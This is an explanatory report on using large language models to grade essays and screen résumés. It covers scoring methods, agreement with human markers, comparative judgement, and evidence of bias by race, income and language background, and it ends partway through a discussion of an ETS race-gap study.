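# Large language models as graders and résumé screeners: their biases and how to reduce them

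## What it means to have a language model score people

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. Teachers, testing bodies and employers have started to use these models to mark essays and sort job applications. Usually they paste in a document, add some instructions and read the answer, without training the model or writing any code.

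Suppose a teacher has thirty student paragraphs on the causes of the First World War. The teacher pastes one into a chat window with a rubric (the written criteria for each score) and asks for a whole number from 1 to 6. The model returns a 4. A recruiter with four hundred applications for one job does much the same with the job advert and a résumé, asking for a "yes" or "no" on whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The model returns "no", and the recruiter moves on to the next application.

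Grading essays and screening résumés both involve scoring, but errors show up differently in them. A grader slightly biased against some writers takes a fraction of a point off each of their essays on average, and over enough essays the bias becomes visible in the average scores. A slight bias in a yes-or-no screening decision makes no difference to most applicants, who are well above or below the cutoff. It changes the result only for the few near the cutoff, who lose an interview, and the recruiter can't tell their rejections from the others.

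### From prompt to score

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If the text contains a grading rubric, a student's paragraph and then the word "Score", the model might give "4" a probability of 0.55, "3" a probability of 0.30 and "5" a probability of 0.12, with the remaining 0.03 spread over all other tokens. If the software always picks the most likely token, the paragraph gets a 4. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, as chat products commonly do, the same paragraph gets a 3 about three times in ten. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so the score also depends on that reasoning and can change when it does.

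The prompt is all the text given to the model, made up of the instructions, the rubric and the document to score. The model uses all of it together to calculate how likely each score is. The rubric affects those probabilities, but so can the spelling, the tone and the name at the top of the document, even if the rubric doesn't mention them.

In zero-shot use, the prompt gives the model instructions but no scored examples. In few-shot use, the prompt also includes a few scored examples, such as three paragraphs that earned a 2, a 4 and a 6. The examples influence the model's answer only while they are in the prompt. They don't change the model itself, because its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, stay fixed while people use it.

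Some screening tools compare embeddings instead of asking a model a question and reading its answer. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. A screener can compute this cosine between the job advert and each résumé, then rank the applicants by the result. This method uses no rubric, and it may favour applicants who happen to write in the same style as the advert.

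Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts them over trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code until the model predicts the next token well. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants, using examples of good replies, ratings of which replies people preferred, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Bias for or against a group can enter at either stage. The people who wrote the pre-training text linked names, places and ways of writing with success and failure, and the model can learn those links. Post-training can pass on the tastes of whoever wrote and rated the replies.

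### Scorers trained for one task

Computer scoring is decades older than ChatGPT. Until recently, a testing company would collect answers to one question, pay people to score them, and fit a statistical model that reproduced those scores from the text. It would then check the model on answers left out of the fitting before using it to score new answers to that question.

Training a scorer on human ratings takes a lot of work. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) brought together six studies of such scorers in hiring. The first used 7,017 answers from more than 6,000 applicants to over 50 organisations. The answers came from seven questions, all meant to assess the ability to give exceptional service. Two trained experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 on a scale that described the behaviour expected at each level. When their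 ratings differed by more than a point, they met to review the definitions and discuss the answer until they were within a point of each other. The scorer was then trained to predict the combined ratings. Employers normally have to repeat this process for each new question, and they regularly replace questions because applicants share them. The study therefore tested whether a scorer trained on some questions could score answers to another. It could, though more reliably in some conditions than in others.

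*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies of these systems published in leading journals since 2016. The machine scores correlated with human ratings about as highly as one human's ratings correlate with another's, at around 0.60 in the first of the studies. The scores also had validity, meaning that they predicted outcomes employers care about, such as supervisors' ratings or staff turnover. The correlation was about 0.20, or 0.40 after the usual statistical corrections, which is comparable to that of mental ability tests. Almost all of the studies also tested for adverse impact, a markedly lower pass rate for women or for a racial minority, and found that machine scoring did not increase it and in some cases slightly reduced it.

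There are reasons to discount these results a little. Campion co-wrote several of the studies under review, and many contributors to Koenig and colleagues' collection worked for Amazon or for firms that sell assessments. An employer whose scorer turned out badly had little reason to write it up for a journal. "Did not increase" is also relative to the previous hiring procedure, which may itself have had plenty of adverse impact. Still, these scorers were tested on real applicants, in some cases against job performance, and most people who score applicants in a chat window don't have evidence that good.

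Campion puts the minimum for training a scorer at many hundreds of scored cases, and says that accurate measurement takes many thousands. The cases also have to be good. A recruiter who skims 100 applications and picks five to interview has read those five closely and the other 95 hardly at all, yet a scorer trained on the recruiter's decisions learns from all 100. Résumés also contain little information to score, because they are short and made up of highlights.

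General-purpose models appeal mostly because they avoid the expense of building a trained scorer, but Campion does not think they share the trained scorers' good record. The review warns against "unbridled use" of machine learning by amateurs, such as a recruiter who asks ChatGPT to score an interview answer. ChatGPT will produce a score, but probably not one accurate enough to replace human judgement. The review advises that, for now, laypeople should not score candidates with language models. Campion offered this judgement in mid-2025, while the relevant studies were still in progress, and models have improved a great deal since, so the claim about accuracy may well be out of date. But a trained scorer still comes with a set of human-scored answers on which somebody measured its errors, while a prompt has no such set unless the user makes one.

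### Three senses of bias

Campion also writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias", and that no study is needed to show this because a machine scores every candidate in exactly the same way. Whether this is right depends on what "bias" means, and the literature on scoring uses the word in at least three senses.

The first kind of bias is different treatment of otherwise identical documents. For example, a model may give different scores to two résumés that match word for word except that one has a man's name at the top and the other a woman's. Researchers look for this with paired audits, in which they submit the same document twice and change only the name or a similar signal. Because the two versions are otherwise the same, researchers don't need to know how good the résumé is.

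Bias in the second sense is scoring error that differs by group when quality is equal. If, among essays that deserve a 4, those by native English speakers average 4.0 and those by second-language writers average 3.6, the scorer is biased in this sense, even though no two of the essays are identical. Measuring this bias requires an independent standard of what each essay deserves, which usually comes from human markers, who have biases too.

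The third sense concerns selection rates, the share of each group that gets through, regardless of why the rates differ. It includes adverse impact and the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. The plaintiffs suing Workday, a maker of hiring software, have relied on this sense.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that 50 in each group are strong candidates. The screener ignores names, but it rejects every weak candidate and everyone whose résumé contains a certain unidiomatic phrase. Among the strong candidates, 10 in group A and 30 in group B use the phrase. Swapping the names on the résumés would change no decisions, so the screener passes the first test. It fails the second because it advances 80% of the strong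 candidates in group A (40 of 50) but only 40% of those in group B (20 of 50). It also fails the third because its overall selection rates are 40% for group A and 20% for group B.

Even a screener that advances every strong candidate and nobody else can fail the third test. If group B has only 25 strong candidates, perhaps because fewer of its members had the chance to learn a program that the job really requires, the selection rates are 50% and 25%, although the screener treats identical résumés identically and makes no errors in either group. Alternatively, the original screener could give group B's names a bonus just large enough to recover the 20 strong candidates it was losing relative to group A. It would then pass the second and third tests but fail the first.

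The first version of this example contradicts Campion's claim. The screener applies one rule to every candidate and has no feelings about any of them, yet it loses three times as many good applicants from one group as from the other. Campion allows that a model trained on biased data will reflect the bias, which concedes most of the claim. The rest of the claim, that a program has no moods or dislikes, is true but doesn't help the 30 people with the wrong phrase.

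Campion's case is stronger on the third sense. Unequal selection rates do not by themselves prove that a scorer is wrong, as the second version of the example shows, and no valid test can erase a real difference in skills. Campion also argues that researchers should treat past hiring data as "innocent until proven guilty" of bias. This is a choice about who carries the burden of proof, and it matters because independent measures of quality are scarce, so the presumption will often stand only for lack of data.

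Even equal treatment is less certain with a general-purpose model than with the systems that Campion reviewed. Because the model samples its output randomly, it can give the same essay a 4 in the morning and a 3 in the afternoon. The builders of a trained scorer can also choose what information it receives. Campion recommends leaving out whatever is unrelated to the job, and says an organisation may prefer to withhold the names of schools and past employers. A recruiter who pastes a whole résumé into a general-purpose model gives it all of this information.

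### Why the biases of a general-purpose model are partly unknown

A trained scorer learns from a particular set of human scores on a particular task. If it marks some group down, the most likely source is those scores or the choice of answers in the set, and people can go back and check both.

A general-purpose model isn't trained to grade a particular school's history paragraphs or screen applicants for a particular employer's vacancy. Its developer may have tested it for fairness in general, but almost certainly not with that school's rubric or that employer's applicants. If it gives second-language writers 3.6 when they deserve 4, the cause might be an association learned from the pre-training text, a bias toward polished prose from post-training, a line in the rubric, or a mixture of these, and the score would look the same in each case.

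Seeing the training data would help narrow this down, but most developers disclose little about it, including many who let anyone download the finished model. Outsiders cannot find out how often the training text paired a given surname with a given occupation, or who rated the replies in post-training and what those raters liked. They also cannot easily rule out that the training text included a public collection of essays with their human marks. If it did, a model might agree well with human markers on that collection and less well on new homework.

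The models also change every few months as developers release new versions and withdraw old ones, and a product can keep its name when the model behind it changes. A careful study of bias takes about a year to run and publish, so it often describes a version that few people still use. Its findings may hold for the newer version or for a reworded prompt, but someone has to rerun the test to find out.

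Anyone can look for these biases by giving a model documents and comparing the scores. But the evidence has to come from tests like this, and the results don't generalize far beyond the model version and prompt tested.

### How common the practice is

Most teachers still don't use AI for grading. Ipsos surveyed 545 American schoolteachers in April and May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). Of these, 62% had used AI for their work, and 15% of those users, or about 9% of all the teachers surveyed, had used it for grading or written feedback. The results don't separate grading from feedback.

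International figures are similar, though older. TALIS, the OECD's survey of teachers in member and other countries, found that 36% of teachers on average used AI in their work in 2024. Euronews (2025) reports that 26% of those users assessed or marked with it, the smallest share for any purpose listed. That is again roughly 9% of all teachers. In Korea, 43% of teachers used AI, and 31% of those used it for assessment or marking. The OECD thinks use has probably grown since.

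Most American public-school teachers have no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. The share was 58% in a Gallup survey of 2,069 teachers from February and March 2026, which Ash and Senseman reported in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. Among the teachers who had some guidance, 36% said it encouraged the practice, 10% said it discouraged it, and 54% said it did neither.

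It is harder to establish how many employers use AI to score applicants. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. But "recruiting" here includes scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, so the share that lets AI score applicants must be smaller than 27%, and the survey did not measure how much smaller. It also covered only organisations with HR staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which is based on a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, found that only 18% of American firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, although those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

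The *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026) from CIPD, Britain's professional body for HR, describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as still "fairly limited". Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO, the country's data-protection regulator, took evidence from more than 30 employers. They had volunteered, so the most careless employers were presumably not among them. The ICO's *Key findings* show that these employers used automated tools early, before any recruiter had spoken to the candidate, to score and rank people from their CVs, written applications and interview answers. They did so mostly for early-career jobs and jobs that attract many applicants. One company in the report gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

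None of these surveys distinguishes purpose-built scorers, developed with thousands of rated answers, from recruiters or teachers using a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the reported use has a record like the one Campion describes. The ICO asked the employers it surveyed about fairness. A few regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias and made sure the developer had tested the tool. Many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, or considered whether its results were discriminatory.

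## Scoring open-ended answers: prompts, rubrics and agreement with human markers

To check a general-purpose model's scores, the user has to define each score in writing, run the model under fixed conditions, and compare its scores with human markers' scores for the same answers. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, divide the work into four stages: prepare a rubric, set aside a quarter of the answers for trying out prompts, score the rest with several models and prompts, and evaluate the results.

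For their test case, Rubin and Grissom asked aspiring school principals in Tennessee how they would recruit teachers. A written question described two candidates. One had an exceptional record of raising achievement but drew complaints from parents about strictness, while the other was well liked but had weaker results. The question ended, "What do you do?" Employers set similar questions in situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask applicants how they would handle it. The 188 written answers averaged 49 words. Rubin and Grissom also transcribed 124 answers to an interview question about filling every vacancy with an effective teacher. These averaged 253 words.

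### Writing the rubric and the prompt

The human markers and the model should use the same rubric, and it has to define its terms. "Leadership", for example, has a particular meaning in a school, and without a definition the model applies the word's usual meaning in its training text. Rubin and Grissom wrote a label, instructions and examples for each item. Their models agreed with humans more closely on concrete items, such as whether an answer gave weight to a candidate's fit with the school's culture, than on how convincing the reasoning was. This is a reason to break a vague quality into specific features that a marker can point to. However, if those features are scored as yes-or-no items, a paragraph can still get full marks by mentioning them all without explaining any.

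Many rubrics distinguish their upper levels only by adjectives, such as "excellent" and "outstanding". Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, suspect that this is one reason models mark badly at the extremes. In their view, an experienced examiner has a feel for the difference, but a model may be unable to link the words to anything in the essay. They did not test this idea, but describing each level by what the work contains takes little effort and also helps human markers.

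The user must also choose between one overall score and separate scores for traits such as content, organisation and use of evidence. Trait scores take longer to check but reveal errors that don't show in the total. In one of Kay and colleagues' set-ups, GPT-4o's overall marks averaged 1.2 points above the human marks on a 100-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but its marks for presentation averaged 8 points below. If a teacher had checked only the totals, students would have received misleading feedback on presentation.

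Total scores are steadier than scores on single criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) studied German students' answers to eight tasks in economics and medicine, each marked by two to five trained people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the human markers' agreement on the average of all the criteria was between 0.57 and 0.75 in every task. Agreement on single criteria could be much lower. In one task, it was 0.04 for whether the student had reached a clear conclusion. So it makes sense to collect scores for each criterion and use them to find faults, but to be wary of basing any decision on one of them.

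A model can score several criteria in one reply or one at a time. Baumartz and colleagues found no approach that was best overall. Asking for one criterion at a time did well in medicine, where a task could have twenty criteria. In economics, the better prompts often included a transcript of the human markers' training meeting.

Adding scored examples to the prompt helps weaker models most. Across the six models Rubin and Grissom tested, adding examples raised agreement with the average human score by 0.07 on the intraclass correlation, which measures the share of variation in scores due to real differences between answers. Including a written rationale with each example raised the gain to 0.10. But the gains were at most 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.06 for GPT-5. Someone with a strong model can reasonably start without examples and add them if the test results are poor. The test must not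 include any answers used as examples.

The prompt should also fix the form of the reply, for instance one whole number for each named trait, so that software can reject anything else. In Rubin and Grissom's study, the better models met all the format requirements in about 99% of replies, and the weakest, Amazon's Nova Lite, in about 93%. The user needs a rule for replies that don't meet them. Baumartz and colleagues counted a missing rating as the lowest possible one. That is a cautious choice in research, but in a classroom a student would lose marks because of a software fault, so running the model again is fairer.

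### Running the model

Each answer should go into a new chat. Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT fifty first-year bioscience essays and a rubric, once one after another in a single chat and once without a shared chat. In the single chat, the average overall mark was about 7 points above the human average for both versions tested, and the marks were more tightly bunched than in any other set-up. The researchers could not explain this, but the earlier essays and marks stay in the prompt and may affect the later marks.

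A model may score the same answer differently from one run to the next. To decide how many runs to average, Rubin and Grissom scored their practice answers fifty times and compared the averages of fewer runs with the average of all fifty. The error fell steeply over the first few runs and then levelled off, and they chose ten.

How much the scores vary depends on the settings. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study of psychology essays, used a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token each time. When the researchers had 100 essays marked again over five days, Gemini 3 Flash gave the identical mark 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Kay and colleagues used the ordinary chat window, as a student or teacher would. Over five runs, the overall mark for a typical essay had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points with GPT-4o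 and 2 with GPT-5.1 Instant. Marks for single criteria varied more, in some cases by about 5 points. That is enough to move an essay across a grade boundary, but averaging several runs is a simple way to reduce this variation.

Scoring an answer several times also helps show whether a person should reread it. Asking the model how confident it is works less well. About nine in ten of the confidence ratings that Rubin and Grissom collected fell between 0.6 and 1, so they hardly separated reliable scores from doubtful ones. The spread of scores over ten runs separated them better, but it cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in every run.

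### Comparing the scores with human marks

For the comparison, two people should independently mark a sample of the answers without seeing the model's scores. With only one marker, the user can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or from that marker's habits. The agreement between two markers also gives a reference point for judging how closely the model agrees with each of them. If experienced teachers agree only moderately on an assignment, a model can't be expected to agree closely with either.

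Rubin and Grissom estimate that marking between 8% and 30% of the written answers in their test set (roughly 11 to 42 answers), depending on the type of item, was enough to put the measured agreement within 5% of its value for the whole set. This is probably too optimistic, because they averaged the result over fifty random samples of each size. Such an average can be accurate even when single samples are far off, and a real user draws only one sample. A teacher with thirty paragraphs would have to mark most of them by hand to learn much about the model, which saves little time unless the same question is used again next year.

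The usual statistic for this comparison is quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the disagreements that occurred with those that would occur if the same two sets of scores were paired at random:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the human scored *i* and the model scored *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the share the human scored *i* multiplied by the share the model scored *j*. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ grows with the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

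Suppose humans give six paragraphs the scores 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and the model gives them 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Every model score is one point too low, so the average squared gap is 1. The average squared gap expected by chance comes from pairing each human score (2, 3 or 4) with each model score (1, 2 or 3). The nine squared gaps are 1, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 9, 4 and 1, which average 21/9, or about 2.33. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/2.33, or about 0.57.

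The model ranked the paragraphs in the same order as the human markers, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is a perfect 1. Kappa is much lower because the model scored every paragraph one point lower than they did. A recruiter who takes the ten best answers would choose the same ones either way, but a teacher with a pass mark of 3 would fail four of the six students, when the human markers would have failed two.

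A low kappa doesn't show what kind of error caused it. If the model had given all six paragraphs a 3, it would have matched the human marks on two, missed the other four by one point, and had the right average. Its kappa would still be 0, because it would not have distinguished between the paragraphs. Anyone reporting kappa should therefore also report the average difference from the human marks and the spread of both sets. Kappa also tends to fall when the answers are all of similar quality, so values from different classes aren't strictly comparable.

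### How well the models do on short answers

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers. All of them used the same ten questions from a public competition and measured agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa. For the best result Hardy found from prompting GPT-4, the shortfall from human agreement was about 1.5 times that of the competition's 2012 baseline.

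Hardy also compared decoders with encoders. Decoders, which include chat models, learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Encoders learn by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. They can't hold a conversation, so researchers train them on scored answers to produce a score. Decoders agreed with humans less than encoders did, by an estimated 0.37. Hardy attributes this to next-word training, which rewards fluent text more than a grasp of what a child meant. However, the comparison is partly between models trained for the task and models given only a prompt. Hardy adjusted for the training approach, but warns against relying on more than the direction of these estimates.

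Two other findings can help teachers choose what to automate. Agreement was lower on reading questions, which require the marker to interpret what the child wrote, than on science questions. And some of the questions on which human markers agreed best were among the hardest for models, so a teacher can't assume that a question is safe to hand over because it is easy for people to mark.

Hardy also notes that many papers using these ten questions leave some out or don't report kappa, and concludes that researchers are hiding poor results. Some may have more innocent reasons, but selective reporting would make the models look better than they are. However, most of this literature tested models that are now several generations old, on misspelled writing by children, so its results may understate how well models can grade.

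Rubin and Grissom got far better results with newer models and adult writers. GPT-4o's average scores differed from the human average by 4% of the scale and GPT-5's by 5%, or about 0.2 points on a five-point item. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed with the average human score more closely than the human markers agreed with one another. This last comparison gives the models a slight advantage, because averaging several markers cancels out some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than any one person.

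The study is encouraging for employers but incomplete. The respondents were research volunteers with no job at stake, and the researchers did not check whether high scorers went on to hire better teachers. There was at least some evidence of that kind for the trained scorers that Campion reviewed. A model that agrees with human markers will also reproduce any errors in their judgement of interview answers.

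In the German study, Baumartz and colleagues tested whether a model could replace one human marker without lowering agreement within the group. They tried 15 models that anyone can download, with many prompts, on 631 answers and 103 criteria (including an overall score for each task). For 91 of the criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human. The models passed for 90 criteria on a second test, which compares the model's closeness to the group with each human's and allows for the model's lower cost.

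This result counts a criterion as a success if at least one combination of model and prompt preserved agreement. Of all the combinations tested on all the criteria, only 14.6% kept agreement at or above its original level. With dozens of attempts at each criterion, some will succeed by luck, and the researchers describe their figures as an upper bound. Agreement was also easiest to preserve where the human markers already disagreed. In economics, the human markers reached even tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria. The study shows that a downloadable model can do this job, which matters to institutions that may not send student work to an outside company. But a user who picks a model and writes a sensible prompt may not get such a result, since most of the combinations tested did not.

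### How well they do on university essays

Longer work is harder to mark. The OpRaise researchers collected 761 psychology essays that students at three British universities had submitted for real assessments, and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark them. They tried 27 prompts per model, from a one-line instruction to a full rubric with information about the usual distribution of marks, and used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompts. The table gives the results for a weighted average of the three models. British universities sort marks into bands (First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third and Fail), and the first column of figures shows how often the models and the examiners chose the same band.

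| University | Same band | Average gap in marks (out of 100) | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Agreement differed among the three universities even though the models, method and subject were the same, so a good result at one is poor evidence about another. Part of the difference may come from the statistic, because Cambridge and Nottingham have the same average gap but quite different kappas, which can happen when one set of marks is more spread out. Manchester Metropolitan's gap of 8.3 marks is larger, so its worse result isn't only due to the statistic.

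OpRaise concludes that none of the systems is good enough yet, but it is less clear how far they fall below a second human examiner. The researchers judged the Cambridge kappa close to what two human markers would normally achieve and the other two lower, but they based this on general expectations for human agreement rather than a second set of marks for the same essays. Kay and colleagues' fifty essays also had only one human marker each. Models and examiners often disagreed on essays in both studies, and in Kay and colleagues' study the overall marks for a single essay could differ by more than 20 points. Without a second human mark for each essay, it is impossible to tell how many of these disagreements were due to model errors.

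### Faults that touch every writer

Some scoring errors affect everyone, whatever their group. The simplest is a severity offset, the average amount by which a model marks above or below humans. The offset depends on the whole set-up, so the same model can be harsh in one set-up and generous in another. Kay and colleagues' human markers gave an average of 66.1. GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 points lower when given only the essay and the rubric, and 7.3 points higher when given all the essays in one chat. A constant offset is fairly easy to correct once the user has human marks for comparison.

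Bunching in the middle of the scale is worse, because it erases differences between good and bad work. In the OpRaise study, every model gave lower marks than examiners to essays the examiners had marked at 75, and higher marks to essays they had marked at 50, by several points on average in both cases. Telling the models about the expected spread of marks and warning them against bunching did not remove the problem. Kay and colleagues found more extreme bunching with ChatGPT. Their statistical model predicts a ChatGPT mark of about 66 for an essay that the human marked at 50, and about 67 for one that the human marked at 80.

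Even a perfect scorer would show some of this pattern, on average giving the lowest-marked essays higher marks than the first examiner did and the highest-marked essays lower ones. Any single examiner's marks are partly luck, and the lowest-marked essays include a disproportionate number of unlucky ones. Kay and colleagues chose essays from across the full range of marks, and only one person had marked each, so this effect could have influenced their figures. But luck can't explain why the models' marks were less spread out, since a second human's marks should vary about as much as the first's. ChatGPT's marks had only 28% to 76% of the variability of the human marks, depending on the set-up and criterion. This narrower spread most disadvantages the strongest students and weak students who needed a warning.

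Models also reward length and elaborate prose. OpRaise's researchers measured word count, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and the use of connecting words. All of these predicted the models' marks but had almost no relation to the examiners' marks. The headline of the university's announcement, ai@cam's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), described this as "style over substance", which overstates the findings because the effects were statistically significant but mostly small, with vocabulary the most consistent. They still matter because students can learn to pad an essay and because style differs between groups of writers.

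Using several models gives limited protection against these faults. The three OpRaise models agreed with one another (kappa above 0.74 for each pair) more closely than their combined marks agreed with examiners at any of the universities. Averaging cancels errors that differ from model to model, but these models tended to err in the same direction.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

One way to avoid a faulty scale is comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better. After many judges have made many such decisions, a statistical procedure places all the pieces on one scale. In the most common version today, each piece has an unknown quality, and a piece of quality *a* beats one of quality *b* with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). A piece one unit better than another should win 73% of the time, and one three units better about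 95%. The procedure finds the qualities that best fit the recorded decisions. AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* explains that an exam board can turn the resulting order into grades by including pieces that mark the grade boundaries.

The case for using AI this way comes mainly from No More Marking, a British company that has run human comparative judgement for about ten years and now sells a version with AI judges. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that it first asked language models to apply a rubric and was disappointed. Even when the overall statistics were good, the models occasionally made large errors that nobody could explain. The company found that comparisons worked much better. It argues that people are also bad at absolute judgements and good at relative ones. For example, most people can't reliably name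 a shade of purple from memory but can easily say which of two is darker.

Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), the company's director of education and chief executive, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two humans judging creative writing choose the same piece about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with humans 82–83% of the time. When the company divided schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results correlated from one session to the next about equally well under both. The AI judges' results for Australian pupils also followed the expected curve, with writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after every assessment and reports that most are human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting.

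A study by Shibata and Miyamura, described by Baumartz and colleagues, gives some independent support for comparing essays in pairs. Five models compared pairs from two essay collections, and this mostly beat other ways of prompting. Comparison also removes the severity offset by design, because a judge that only picks the better essay cannot score both too high or too low.

Comparing essays in pairs does not remove the reward for length, since the longer essay can win for being longer. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge this danger, giving it as an example of a measure that is consistent but meaningless. A program that simply counted words would pass two of their three checks. Its scores would rise with age, because older children write more, and would be stable between sessions, because a child who writes a lot this term will probably do so next term. The third check, agreement with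 human judges, is better evidence. But that figure depends on which pieces the company paired, because judges readily agree when one essay is very good and the other very bad, so it can't be compared with OpRaise's 63% or 35%.

No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and teachers the rest, so that people see each piece twice. That implies about twenty comparisons per piece, or 300 for a class of thirty, which a model can do easily but would be a heavy load for a teacher. The company describes the human share on its site as a safeguard, because staff can review every case where a person and the AI disagreed. A reader objected that such disagreements concern individual comparisons. A pupil who appeals is disputing a grade, and the only recorded explanation for it is a list of other pupils' work that the judges preferred.

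## Which writers the models mark too low or too high

Bunched scores and a reward for elaborate vocabulary affect every writer, but they may disadvantage some groups more than others. For example, second-language writers tend to use a narrower range of words, so a scorer that rewards range will give them lower scores. This effect is hard to show because the groups may also differ in how well they write.

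### Why a gap between groups proves little

A group may average lower because its essays are weaker as well as because the scorer is biased. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, tried to separate these causes in human scores. In a large collection of persuasive essays by American middle and high school students, the better-off students averaged 0.67 points more on a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers had a language model rewrite each essay several times in different styles while keeping its argument. They then used statistical models of the human scores to predict each version's score. By their estimate, 69% of the gap came from content, 26% from style and 5% from a difference in how markers scored the two groups. These figures assume that the rewrites did not change the content and that content and style contribute separately to a score, and neither is exactly true. Still,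 if content accounts for anything like 69% of the gap, most of the gap would remain under an unbiased scorer.

A better test compares the model's score with a human score for the same essay, and asks whether the difference depends on the group:

bias = average of (model − human) in group A − average of (model − human) in group B

If a model marks everyone 0.5 points below the human markers, its bias against any group is 0. If it marks native speakers 0.5 points below and second-language writers 0.8 points below, its bias against second-language writers is 0.3 points.

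Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* therefore proposes that scores should be accurate enough in every group and about equally accurate across groups, in addition to not being systematically higher or lower than human scores in any group. The researchers could not run the usual comparison between demographic groups because their essays came without demographic data. A teacher may know the students' backgrounds but have too few essays per group to learn much from comparing them.

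These comparisons treat the human scores as correct. Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-4 on essays from Duolingo's English test, describe human scoring as the gold standard despite markers' well-known fatigue and bias. Suppose human markers give writers of some dialect 0.3 points less than their essays deserve. A model that copies the markers will look fair, and a model that scores the essays correctly will look 0.3 points too generous to those writers. Hiding the writers' names from the markers helps, but the markers can still react to the dialect.

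### Race, income and gender

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 argumentative essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection from American middle and high schools that records each writer's background. They used essays that had never been public, so the model was unlikely to have had them in its training data. The prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that earned it.

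The researchers measured gaps in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. In GPT-4o's scores, Asian and Pacific Islander students were 0.71 ahead of Black students. The gap was 0.38 by family income, 0.34 between English learners and other students, and 0.08 by gender. These are raw gaps, so they don't show bias by themselves. The human scores had a similar pattern.

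The researchers also compared GPT-4o's average with the human average inside each group. Most of the differences were too large to be chance, but all were below 0.5, the level at which the researchers thought a difference would matter in practice. They concluded that bias was minimal, which is a reasonable description of the averages, but the threshold is lenient. Scores on a six-point scale like this one typically have a spread of about one point, so a group could lose almost half a point without crossing it.

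GPT-4o bunched its scores, giving more 3s and 4s than the human markers and no 6s, which makes the result harder to interpret. A scorer that gave everyone a 3 would show no gap between groups but, as Burleigh and colleagues point out, it could still give strong writers from low-scoring groups lower marks than a human would.

An older experiment found a difference by race. In June 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS gave GPT-4o 13,121 school essays and a rubric, with no scored examples. The Hechinger Report published their results. GPT-4o's marks averaged 2.8, and human markers' averaged 3.7. White, Black and Hispanic students each scored about 0.9 points below their human marks, and Asian American students about 1.1 below (3.2 against 4.3).

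Some of that extra penalty probably comes from bunching. Asian American students had the highest human scores, and a model that avoids high marks lowers the best writers' scores most. GPT-4o gave three 6s, while the human markers gave 732. A rule that gave every essay two-thirds of its human score plus a third of a point would turn the human averages of 3.7 and 4.3 into 2.8 and 3.2, matching GPT-4o's averages without using race.

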